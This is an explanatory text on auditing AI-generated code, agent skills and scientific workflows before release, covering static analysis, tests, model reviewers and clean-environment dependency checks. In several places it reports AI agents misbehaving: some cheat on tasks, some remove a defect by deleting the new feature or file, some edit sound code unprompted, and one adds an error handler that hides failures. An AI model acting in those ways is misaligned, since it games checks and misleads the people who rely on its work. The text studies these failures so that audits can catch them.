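# Screening AI-generated code and reusable research artifacts before release

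## What is checked before generated code is released

AI coding agents are language models that can run commands and edit files. Programmers and researchers use them to write and change software, analyse data and, more recently, write instructions for other agents. An *artifact* is anything an agent produces for others to run or reuse. A *release-readiness audit* is a set of checks used to decide whether to release an artifact, restrict it, return it for repair or reject it. Software teams audited code long before agents existed, but agents produce far more of it, and the person who releases the code may never have read it.

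### Four kinds of artifact

A *complete project* contains source code, usually some tests and a description, and a *manifest*, the file that lists the packages it needs (requirements.txt in Python, package.json in JavaScript). Packages are other people's code, so a project of two hundred lines can depend on many thousands more. A *code change* is the set of lines that an agent proposes to add to an existing project or delete from it. Reviewers need to see the surrounding code to judge a change, because one that looks correct by itself may still break something elsewhere.

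A *scientific workflow* chains programs together to turn data into results. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) gives the example of a workflow for finding disease-causing variants in a family's DNA, which cleans the raw sequencing reads, aligns them to a reference genome, picks out the variants and looks each one up in a database. The workflow contains the programs, their settings and pointers to the reference data, and any of these can be wrong.

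An *agent skill* is a reusable package of instructions for an AI agent. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. The official Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short block of metadata called the frontmatter. The frontmatter must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Instructions in ordinary prose follow. Folders for scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. An agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it loads the name and description of every installed skill, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the whole SKILL.md, and it opens the other files only as needed.

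*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the opening of a skill that Anthropic wrote for building web pages. Under its instructions, the agent runs a script to set up the project, edits the generated code, runs another script to bundle everything into a single HTML file, and shows the result to the user. The fifth step, testing, is optional.

*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 78% of skills contain code and virtually all contain written instructions, which no compiler checks. Destefanis and colleagues point out that a vague description can keep an agent from loading a skill at all, and that unclear instructions can misdirect the agent without any error message. The official validator checks the frontmatter and the naming rules, so a skill with a valid header and an empty scripts folder would pass. *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026),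 an audit of 75 medical research skills, found an empty scripts folder in a skill that declared functions but implemented none of them.

### From prompt to release

In an invented example, an analyst at a health authority asks an agent for a table listing the five districts with the most asthma admissions in 2015 beside the five with the most in 2025, and for a paragraph on whether air pollution explains the difference. The agent writes a small Python project, which the analyst wants to publish so that other authorities can run it on their own data. Someone could check the project at seven points.

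1. Before any code exists there is a plan. The agent has to pick the data files, decide what counts as an asthma admission, and choose between raw counts and rates per head. An auditor can hold those choices against the request.
2. Once the source code exists, an auditor can read it, scan it for known faults and run tests on it.
3. The manifest names packages. Each of them should exist and deserve trust.
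4. Installing the project in a *clean environment*, a fresh machine or container with only the operating system and the language's basic tools, shows whether the manifest is complete.
5. A second run should give the same table, and a hand count for one district should agree with it.
6. The paragraph about pollution needs data and a method that bear it out, and any citations in it should be real.
7. Finally someone combines the results into a decision, by adding up scores or by means of veto gates (checks whose failure rejects the artifact whatever its other scores).

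The plan behind generated code deserves more attention than it tends to get, because good code can still analyze the wrong data. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) sorted the wrong answers that data-analysis agents had delivered. The most common fault was in scope or selection, meaning the agent had used the wrong data or the wrong part of it.

### Five things that "it works" can mean

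The most basic claim about the asthma project is that it runs, meaning that it starts, finishes and reports no error. The agent has probably confirmed this on its own machine, but the project may still fail on another. If the agent installed a plotting package early in the session and left it out of the manifest, the project will crash on any machine that lacks the package. Code written without AI can also fail on other machines. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a U.S. National Academies report, lists an attempt to build the software behind 231 computer-systems studies. All of it had presumably run for its authors, but the attempt succeeded for only 108 of the studies.

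Software can also run without crashing on different operating systems and give different answers. Chemistry World reported on a script for calculating nuclear magnetic resonance signals, which chemists use to work out the structure of a molecule. The script ran to the end on both Windows 10 and Linux, but it gave the correct value on Windows and a slightly wrong one on Linux. It had to pair each file of energies with the matching file of signals, and it relied on the operating system to list the files in order, which some operating systems don't do.

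The National Academies define *reproducibility* as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, methods, code, and conditions of analysis. *Replicability* means obtaining consistent results across separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. *Generalizability* is the extent to which a result applies to other contexts or populations. Results can be consistent without being identical, because parallel processors can round the same sum differently from run to run. An auditor then has to set an acceptable range, which requires some understanding of what causes the differences.

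Computing papers can use "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses, because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main society, swapped its definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). In ACM's current usage, an independent group *reproduces* a result with the author's own artifacts and *replicates* it with artifacts that the group develops itself. Badges from before the change keep the old meaning. ACM's definition of replication still differs a little from that of the National Academies, which requires new data rather than new artifacts. Under either definition, a release audit mostly tests reproducibility, and replication requires another study.

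Reproducible output can still be wrong, because rerunning a script that contains a mistake repeats the mistake, as the National Academies note. One agent that Yan and colleagues studied had to put two Top-5 rankings side by side, a task much like the asthma table. It merged the lists without specifying which rows belonged together, so every row of one was paired with every row of the other, giving 25 rows instead of five. Running the merge again will give the same 25. Yan and colleagues also audited the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that verifies its own plan as it works. It scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks, and in 405 of those it returned a result that looked normal. Such silent errors occurred in about 38% of all tasks, though DS-STAR was run with only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

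Corpas and colleagues report that an auditor gave an empty file to a shared skill that matches drugs to a patient's genes. The skill returned "all-normal" results, with recommended dosages for 51 drugs. When they repeated the test on the current version, it stopped with an error.

The claim also has to be checked. Even if every cell in the asthma table is correct, the table does not show that pollution explains the change, and correct computation does little to settle that question. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. They assigned some agents a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration belief, and instructed all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. The pro-immigration agents tended to report that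 immigration raises support, while the anti-immigration agents tended to report that it lowers support. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear.

Reviewers passed most of the analyses. Across this and three similar questions, a model checking for major methodological errors passed 137 of 160 analyses, and a majority of three experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. The model and the experts worked from summaries about as detailed as a typical publication, so they did not see the 99 models that each agent had left out.

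AI agents can reach opposite conclusions from the same data without anyone planting a belief in them. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. For one hypothesis, the median trend was +1.6% or −0.6% a year, depending on whether the agents used the absolute or the signed version of a single statistic. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that independent runs on three other datasets also often reversed the verdict on a hypothesis. Gao and Xiao then had agents rework ten published studies from a management journal. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten, but in two of them, none of the alternative analyses that the agents rated valid kept the published conclusion statistically significant. The original researchers might well dispute what the agents counted as valid, which would be a scientific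 disagreement that rerunning the code cannot settle.

How many of these properties an artifact needs depends on its purpose. Auslander (2026) argues in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* that code that runs is enough for many uses in industry, while research needs correct conclusions. This standard seems too low for industry, since a billing program can run and still overcharge customers. But because a billing program makes no scientific claim, its audit only needs to check that the output is correct.

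### Checks and their errors

A *deterministic check* applies fixed rules or a computation and always gives the same verdict on the same input. One rule in RADAR, Yan and colleagues' system, guards against the 25-row mistake by rejecting a merge of two multi-row tables unless the agent specifies how the rows pair up or asks for every combination. Another rule rejects a search for "United States" in a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada", but it applies only when RADAR has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a partial preview may appear further down.

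A rule-based check gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 31 rule-based checks on 138,133 public skills and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. The most common defect, found in 52.3% of skills, is a lack of guidance on when an agent should use the skill. The second most common, found in 44.3%, is less serious and consists of a heading that repeats the skill's name. Zhang and colleagues tested each rule on two sample files, one with the defect and one without, and every rule gave the correct results. This suggests that the rules work as designed, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong on real skills.

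A *model reviewer* is a language model that judges the artifact. It can interpret prose, so it might detect that the pollution paragraph does not follow from the table, which a fixed rule would probably miss. Its verdict may also change from one run to the next, and it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Hou and colleagues use both methods. A Python script carries out the first three steps of their audit, and an agent running Anthropic's model Claude carries out the other five.

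*Expert review* is judgement by a person who knows the field. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an error in AI-written scientific code that was valid as code and plausible in context but wrong in meaning. Automated checks alone did not find the error, and finding it took a lot of testing and a reviewer who was trying to break the software.

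All of these checks can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a defective artifact that a check lets through, and a *false alarm* is a sound artifact that it flags. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) measured both for a rule that flags skills with risky capabilities, such as bundled executable files. On 200 labelled skills, fewer than 2 in 100 flags were false alarms, but the rule missed about 19 in 100 of the risky skills. False alarms do less harm than false passes, which reach users, unless there are so many that reviewers stop reading them.

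Calculating either rate requires knowing which artifacts are defective. Seddik's labels came from two Claude models, with a manual decision wherever they differed. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the model reviewer and the expert majority agreed on 28 of 40 analyses. Either the model or the experts could have been wrong about the other 12.

### Why reuse raises the stakes

A mistake in the asthma project would spoil one table if the project stayed on the analyst's laptop, but it would recur in the tables of every other authority that ran it. The magnetic resonance script, released in 2014, is a precedent. It had more than 150 citations by the time a paper exposed its fault in 2019, though Chemistry World cautions that probably not all the citing studies used the code.

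Skills have no central registry and get no formal review; developers spread them by copying the folder. In July 2026 Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from public GitHub repositories, and 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the originals began as notes for a single task or repository.

Seddik used file histories to reconstruct who copied skills from whom. One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies. Only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source, so correcting an original leaves most copies unchanged. Copied code files receive security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases, but the comparison is unfair to skills because a security fix is more urgent than the average edit. Where an installer had recorded a skill's true source, Seddik's method identified it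 in only 26.7% of cases, usually pointing to a large catalogue instead. The lineages are therefore better evidence of how skills spread than of who wrote them.

Reviewing skills already in circulation prevents only some high-risk adoptions. Seddik tested this with a cut-off of 1 April 2026. Reviewing the 100 repositories ranked highest by a model of copying behaviour would have prevented 14.9% of the high-risk skill adoptions after that date, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most GitHub stars. Even reviewing repositories ranked with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the adoptions involved skills that did not yet exist at the cut-off and could only have been caught by a check at release.

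## Checking source code with static analysis, tests and model reviewers

Suppose that the agent working on the asthma project wrote this Python function to rank the districts.

```python
def top_districts(rows, year, n=5):
    """Return the n districts with the most asthma admissions."""
    totals = {}
    for row in rows:
        if row["year"] == year:
            totals[row["district"]] = row["admissions"]
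    return sorted(totals, key=lambda d: totals[d], reverse=True)[:n]
```

The agent also wrote a test with two rows for 2025, one giving North 40 admissions and one giving South 90. The test expects South to come first, and it passes. But the health authority's real file has a row for each hospital. When the function reaches another hospital in the same district, its sixth line overwrites the district's figure instead of adding to it. If North has two hospitals with 60 and 50 admissions, the function records 50 for North instead of 110, and South wrongly comes first with 90.

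An auditor can look for such a defect with tests, a model reviewer or static analysis, which examines the code without running it. All three can miss this bug.

### Static analysis

A static analyser takes source code and returns a list of findings, each with a line number and the rule that the line breaks. It first parses the code into a tree of statements and expressions, and stops if it finds an error such as a missing bracket. It can then use the tree to check that every name has a definition. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the open-source project Firecrawl in which the coding agent Devin used an undefined variable, `cache`. The program crashed whenever it reached that line, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix it.

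Type checking compares the kind of value a function should receive with the kind it is given, and reports mismatches such as a word in place of a number. Python lets programmers leave out type declarations, and `top_districts` has none, so a type checker has little to compare.

Rule matching searches the code's syntax tree for risky patterns, such as an error handler that catches every error and ignores it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, added such a handler to the web-archiving tool ArchiveBox, where it hid any failure to load a metadata file.

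The most elaborate technique traces data from where it enters a program to a dangerous call. In Microsoft's Data Formulator, GitHub Copilot wrote code that inserted a user-supplied table name directly into a database query, so an attacker could have added their own commands. A tracing rule follows the name through each assignment and function call, and reports a problem if the name reaches the query without passing through a step that makes it safe.

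`top_districts` passes all of these checks. It parses, every name in it has a definition, and it makes no dangerous calls. The file has several rows per district, but an analyser can't detect that from the code.

Analysers also miss violations of rules that developers keep in a contributor guide or in their heads. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in proposed changes to open-source projects and checked them with nine free analysers, using the analysers' default settings. Together they found 8. Most of the 23 they missed broke a project's own rules, such as which parts of the program may import which others. Some of the analysers accept custom rules, but someone has to write them.

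Analysers raise false alarms too. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 findings by hand, 85.9% described a real issue. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded 1,612 findings from the analyser SonarQube as false alarms, at least a third of everything it had reported.

### How often generated code has defects

Liu and colleagues ran analysers on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits (saved code changes) from 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit was marked as the work of one of five assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. The rate ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though people may give the assistants different kinds of work.

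Most of these issues are minor. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it, made up 89.3%, while 6.0% were correctness faults and 4.7% were security issues. The assistants fixed slightly more smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the repository. Every commit in the sample involved AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether people do better.

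*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) used the analyser CodeQL to scan public GitHub files attributed to AI tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives the number of files as 7,703. CodeQL found a recognised type of weakness in 12.1% of them. The rate was 16% to 19% for Python, depending on the AI tool, and 2.5% to 7.1% for TypeScript.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions with versions that three models each wrote from the functions' descriptions. The table gives the percentage of functions in which the analyser Semgrep found a security weakness. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C.

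| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Java | 3.0 | 8.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| C | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 6.7 |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java. The totals were close in C, but people's code had more of the most severe findings, mainly buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. Qwen scored well in C partly because about 16% of its C outputs were empty or would not parse, and Semgrep can't report weaknesses in code it can't parse.

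Human-written code isn't clearly better than generated code on defects other than security weaknesses. In Python, analysers flagged 55% of the human functions and 39% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. But 47% of the findings in human Python code came from a single rule against using parts of an object marked as internal, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. The generated functions were also about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out error handling and edge cases, which would leave less code for the analysers to flag.

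These models were old by late 2026, so Improta and colleagues added a smaller trial with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. On 600 tasks, Claude's code had at least one ordinary defect about as often as the human code (65% against 64%), but it had a security weakness more often (30.2% against 22.7%). The security gap was clearest in Python. Rates were high for both Claude and people because the trial used tasks on which the older models had done badly. The results can be used to compare Claude with people on hard tasks, but not to estimate how often Claude's everyday code is insecure.

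None of these counts measures whether the functions work as described. Kashif and colleagues assessed both functionality and design quality in ten applications that they built with the AI code editor Cursor, averaging about 17,000 lines each. Judged by hand, the applications scored 91% for working as intended. The analysers CodeScene and SonarQube still reported 1,305 and 3,193 design flaws respectively, with duplicated code and overlong functions among the most common. The two tools agreed on only 133 issues, so a project's score depends heavily on which one the auditor uses. The study included no human-built applications for comparison.

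Other flaws appear only when an auditor compares files. One file may call a field `user_name` while another calls it `username`, or the code may read a setting that the project never declares. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, wrote detectors for eight types of mismatch and related faults, such as a function that is declared to return a value but sometimes returns nothing. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024, carry out tasks from real repositories. The 336 outputs contained 67 failures. Type checkers caught two, and the projects' tests and two security scanners caught none. Tasks that involved several parts of a project produced about 45 failures per 100 outputs, compared with 16 for tasks confined to one file.

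Mothukuri and Parizi then ran the detectors on 43 AI-generated repositories from GitHub and got 1,152 findings in 35 of them. Some of the findings may be harmless. The detectors count a setting as missing if it isn't in any configuration file in the repository, but developers often deliberately keep passwords and secret keys out of the repository and enter them on the server.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

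A test runs the program on an input and passes if the output matches the expected one. Tests can catch wrong answers that static analysis cannot recognise, and a second test with two hospitals in North would have exposed the bug in `top_districts`. They miss bugs that appear only on inputs nobody thought to include. An agent that assumed one row per district when it wrote the function will probably assume the same when it writes the test.

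Benchmarks for coding agents can be used to measure how much tests miss. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real issues from GitHub projects, and a patch (the proposed code change) succeeds if it passes tests from the project. Another research team later wrote stronger tests, called SWE-ABS, for the same tasks. Of 14,446 patches by 39 agents that had passed the original tests, the stronger tests rejected 2,682, or 18.6%, according to *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026).

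Such patches often fix only part of the problem. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes models that make the failing test pass but neglect related behaviour elsewhere in the code. One patch by Claude, for instance, lacked the matching code for reading saved data back in.

Tests can also fail correct code. A test for `top_districts` that expected tied districts in alphabetical order would reject a correct function, since the request included no rule for breaking ties. Real benchmarks contain many tests like this. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents examined each flagged task and a researcher made the final decisions, judging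 200 tasks broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

In some broken tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the instructions never mentioned. In others, the instructions omitted a requirement that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests also covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, which suggests that agents are worse at noticing what a test leaves out. The true share of broken tasks may be above 30%, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

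According to OpenAI, the tests are strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Shen and colleagues found the same problem in the SWE-ABS tests. They reclassified seven "wrong" patches as correct because the failing test depended on a detail such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. An auditor should therefore read a failing test before counting it against the artifact.

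Tests that an agent wrote or could alter are weak evidence, because some agents cheat on tasks. Among the newest models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Even good tests miss some problems. Maintainers reject some changes that pass every test, and a project that passes on one machine may not start in a clean environment.

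### Model reviewers

A model reviewer receives the code change and a description of what it should do. It may also get the rest of the repository and permission to run commands. It returns a verdict, usually with comments. A model with access to the hospital file would have a good chance of spotting the fault in `top_districts`. Without the file, its only hint that the numbers should be sums is the variable name `totals`.

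Shen and colleagues tested model reviewers on 90 patches for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the original benchmark tests. After checking the labels, they counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could read the repository and write and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix.

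At low effort, the models accepted between 65% and 78% of the wrong patches. At high effort, Opus accepted 45%, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. The reviewers rejected correct patches much less often, in 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%) across all nine combinations of model and effort.

In a release audit of 1,000 Django patches that pass the original tests, about 167 would be wrong, based on Shen and colleagues' finding that stronger tests reject 16.7% of such patches. Opus at high effort would accept 45% of the wrong patches, or about 75. If it also rejected 9% of the 833 correct patches, it would reject about 75 of them and accept 758. The share of wrong patches would fall from roughly 17% before review to 9% among those accepted, but more than 40% of the rejected patches would be correct.

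That is a real improvement, and the Opus reviews cost less than nine cents each on average. It is still too weak for a veto gate. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this, even though two of them work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses this kind of gate.

Shen and colleagues' result may understate how well the models judge patches. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. When they left those patches out, they could no longer show that any model did better at high effort than at low effort.

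Other studies test model reviewers against known defects, and the models miss most of them. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, gave eight leading models 350 pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. When shown only the changed lines, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when given more context, such as the rest of the file. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of known defects. The comments of one commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, were useful 78.0% of the time, but it detected only 8.1% of the defects, so a team that judged it by its comments alone would not see how much it missed.

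### Giving agents an external rule checker

Analysers follow fixed rules and models can interpret code, so it makes sense to combine them. Wynter's experiment, published in November 2026, did this with CodeAssure, a commercial program that checks code against a project's own rules. Wynter wrote 30 pull requests for ten open-source projects in five languages, planting 31 defects in 25 of them and leaving five correct. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times alone and five times with the checker. Wynter told the models working alone to review the change and fix any problems, and told those using the checker to fix whatever it reported. Each report gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch.

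In the table, a repair counts only if the defect is gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there. Each model made 125 runs on defective changes and 25 on correct ones under each condition.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, with checker | Correct changes edited, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 runs | 7 runs | 64% |
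| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 runs | 2 runs | 100% |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 runs | 0 runs | 80% |

The checker helped most where the rule could not be inferred from the code. When a defect was visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name, the agents repaired it without the checker in 14 or 15 of 15 runs. They repaired violations of a project's architecture rules in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without the checker and in 35 to 45 with it. A review by GitHub Copilot, which had no special knowledge of those rules, did not significantly change the repair rate of either model that Wynter tried it with.

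Agents working alone often got rid of a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. Fable, the largest of the three models, did this in 44 of its 125 runs. An audit that checked only whether the defect was gone would have scored Fable at 80% instead of 45%. CodeAssure reports such deletions to the agent. When Wynter switched this feature off, deletions rose from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. The feature reports only deletions of whole files, though, and in 21 runs across the study, agents kept a Python file but removed the new behaviour from it.

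On the five correct pull requests, agents working alone edited code in 64% to 100% of runs, and Fable deleted the feature altogether in its remaining 20% of runs. With the checker, the three models made no edits in any of their 75 runs. This contrast is less impressive than it looks because the checker had reported nothing, so an agent told to fix its findings had nothing to do. Wynter did not test giving both groups the same instructions. The nine free analysers also reported nothing on the changed lines of these pull requests, so a different tool might have prevented edits just as well. The runs do show that an agent asked to look for problems in sound code will usually change something, and each of those changes then needs checking.

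The repair rates also have limitations. Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, and had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Few real projects document their rules so completely. The agents had no compilers and could not run tests, which probably hurt them most in Rust and C++, the languages of all 50 repairs that failed to compile. Wynter did not run the projects' tests on the repaired code either, so some of it may compile and still be wrong.

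In one pull request, CodeAssure made an agent's work worse. A function had gained a new required input, and four existing calls did not supply it. CodeAssure reported only one of them. Without CodeAssure, Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs. With it, Haiku fixed only the reported call in four of five runs, and CodeAssure then reported no remaining problems although the other three calls were still broken.

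## Running a project in a clean environment and tracing its dependencies

Suppose, as before, that the agent installed the plotting package matplotlib for the asthma project but left it out of the manifest. The project may also depend on folders the agent created or settings it changed during the session. An auditor can find such faults before release by running the project in a clean environment, as the first outside user would.

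### The procedure

Auditors usually run the test in a *container*, an isolated environment on an ordinary computer with its own files and software. A container starts from an *image*, a saved set of files, so an auditor can delete a container and create an identical one at any time.

1. Create a container from an image that holds only the operating system and the language's basic tools. Copy in the files meant for release and nothing else.
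2. Install what the manifest names, using the language's package manager (pip for Python, npm for JavaScript, Maven for Java). Add nothing by hand.
3. Run the program with the command given in its instructions, and check that it produces the output it should.
4. If anything fails, save the full error message, then reject the project or return it for repair.
5. After a repair, delete the container and start again from the beginning.
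6. Once the program runs, run it again under a tracer, a tool that logs every file the program opens.
7. Compare the packages that the manifest names with the packages that the package manager installed and the packages that the program opened.

A container reused after a repair may still hold files from earlier attempts. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) measured how often this causes failures in *BenchMeUp*, a system in which agents build test cases for software research. The system reran the agents' setup scripts in fresh containers during the work. Of the 198 test cases the agents eventually completed, 108 had failed at least one rerun. There were 170 failures in all, and 82 of them occurred because the build relied on something left over in the agent's own container.

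The check on the output must also be demanding. Matter (2026), in the student report *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, cites an experiment on agents that set up existing projects. 90% of the projects passed when a static analyser looked for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the imports were run inside the container. *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark for setting up research software, uses a stricter check. A hidden checker reruns an experiment from the project, sometimes on a small sample of the data, and looks in the output for evidence that the experiment took place. To guard against false alarms, *DeployBench* confirmed that each of its 51 checkers accepts a correct setup built separately on a fresh machine.

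### How often generated projects run

*Executable reliability* is the share of an agent's projects that run in a clean environment with no manual fixes. It is a minimal standard, because a project counts as a success even if its answers are wrong.

The term comes from Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), who measured it in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*. They gave the same 100 prompts to three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts covered work such as web scraping, machine learning and database access, and asked for a manifest listing every dependency and its version. They reset the test machine after every project. Of the 300 projects, 205 ran as delivered.

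| Agent | Python (40 each) | JavaScript (35 each) | Java (25 each) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| All three | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures, though the paper's subtitle, *An Empirical Study of Dependency Gaps*, suggests they caused most of them. Bugs in the code, such as variables with no initial value or imports that pointed to the wrong folder, caused 50. In 16 cases the output was too malformed to process, 4 involved conflicts with the system, and 15 had other causes. Fixing a failed project by hand took 15 minutes on average.

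The count of 10 somewhat understates the number of manifest problems. The code bugs include malformed Maven files (the manifests for Java projects), and the "other" category includes version conflicts, in which two packages need incompatible versions of a third. Even so, an audit that only compared the manifest with the code's import statements would have missed most of these failures, while running the projects exposed all of them.

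Some of the paper's other figures conflict. Its table of missing packages lists 13 projects, or 4.3% of the total, but the text also puts the share at 13%. The ratios of runtime to declared packages are not safe to quote as a measure of what generated programs use. Vangala and colleagues report that projects needed 13.5 times as many packages at runtime as they declared, but a chart gives ratios of 2.5 for Python, 1.0 for JavaScript and 9.5 for Java, and no average of those three can reach 13.5. An equation for the same quantity gives 12.3, 9.7 and 18.4, which do average 13.5. For JavaScript and Java, they also took their counts from the package manager's list, which includes packages that the program never loads.

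### Letting the agents repair their failures

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026), a larger study by two of the same researchers, let the agents try to fix failed projects. It used 50 tasks, such as summarising a data file, encrypting a document or fitting a regression line. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist each did every task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, producing 600 projects. Claude Code then repeated all its tasks twice in new conversations, adding 400 more. The researchers handled all 1,000 runs by hand, copying the error message into the conversation whenever a project failed in its container. The agent could then revise the code and the manifest up to ten times.

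How often first attempts ran varied widely by tool and language. Claude's ran 96% of the time in JavaScript and 86% in Python, but 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. Codex's ranged from 44% in C++ to 88% in Python and JavaScript. Gemini's ran 32% of the time in Python and 80% in C++, while the other two did much better in Python than in C++.

After repair, the differences nearly disappeared. Claude reached 100% in all four languages, Codex in all but C++ (94%), and Gemini in all but Java (96%) and C++ (98%). Most repairs took one to three rounds, and nearly all the longer ones were in C++.

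An auditor who saw only the final results would rate the three agents as almost equal. The number of rounds still matters, partly because each round takes time and the agent can rewrite the program in any of them. A reviewer's approval of the first version doesn't cover the version that finally ran.

C++ programs often need *system libraries*, such as OpenSSL for encryption, to be already installed on the machine. The test containers had none of the usual ones. A missing system library caused 28 of Claude's 32 failed first attempts in C++, compared with 5 of 28 for Codex and none of 10 for Gemini. Claude repaired all 28 of its attempts after seeing the error.

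If the image had included those libraries, Claude's first-attempt success rate in C++ might have been as high as 92% instead of 36%. Whether the 28 failures were false alarms depends on where people will run the program. Many developers have OpenSSL's files on their machines, but a minimal server image may not include them. An executable-reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the image. The best image for an audit matches the intended users' machines or, if those differ, the one with the least software installed.

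### Declared, installed and loaded packages

Vangala and Malik also compared three sets of packages to measure how well the manifests matched what the programs used. The *declared* set, D, contains the packages the agent's first manifest lists. The *installed* set, I, contains everything the package manager puts on the machine. The *loaded* set, L, contains the packages whose files the program opens when it runs.

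The declared dependencies are easy to read if the manifest is a plain list. Some older Python projects use setup.py, a program that can assemble its list as it runs. *YUL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking dependencies as agents add them, gives the example of a DeepSeek run that added a testing package with the line `TEST_REQUIRES.append("mock")`. The tool could not read that declaration without running the file. A format such as pyproject.toml, which holds the list as data, is therefore easier to audit.

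The installed set is usually larger than the declared one because packages depend on other packages. Vangala and Malik give the example of a manifest that names only pandas, a Python package for working with tables. When pip installs pandas, it automatically adds five transitive dependencies, which are numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six. The growth ratio is therefore 6, since one declared package leads to six installed packages.

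Vangala and Malik used a tracer called Sciunit to find the loaded set. A program opens files through requests to the operating system, and Sciunit records each request. If the log shows that the program opened a file in the folder where pip installed numpy, then numpy belongs to the loaded set.

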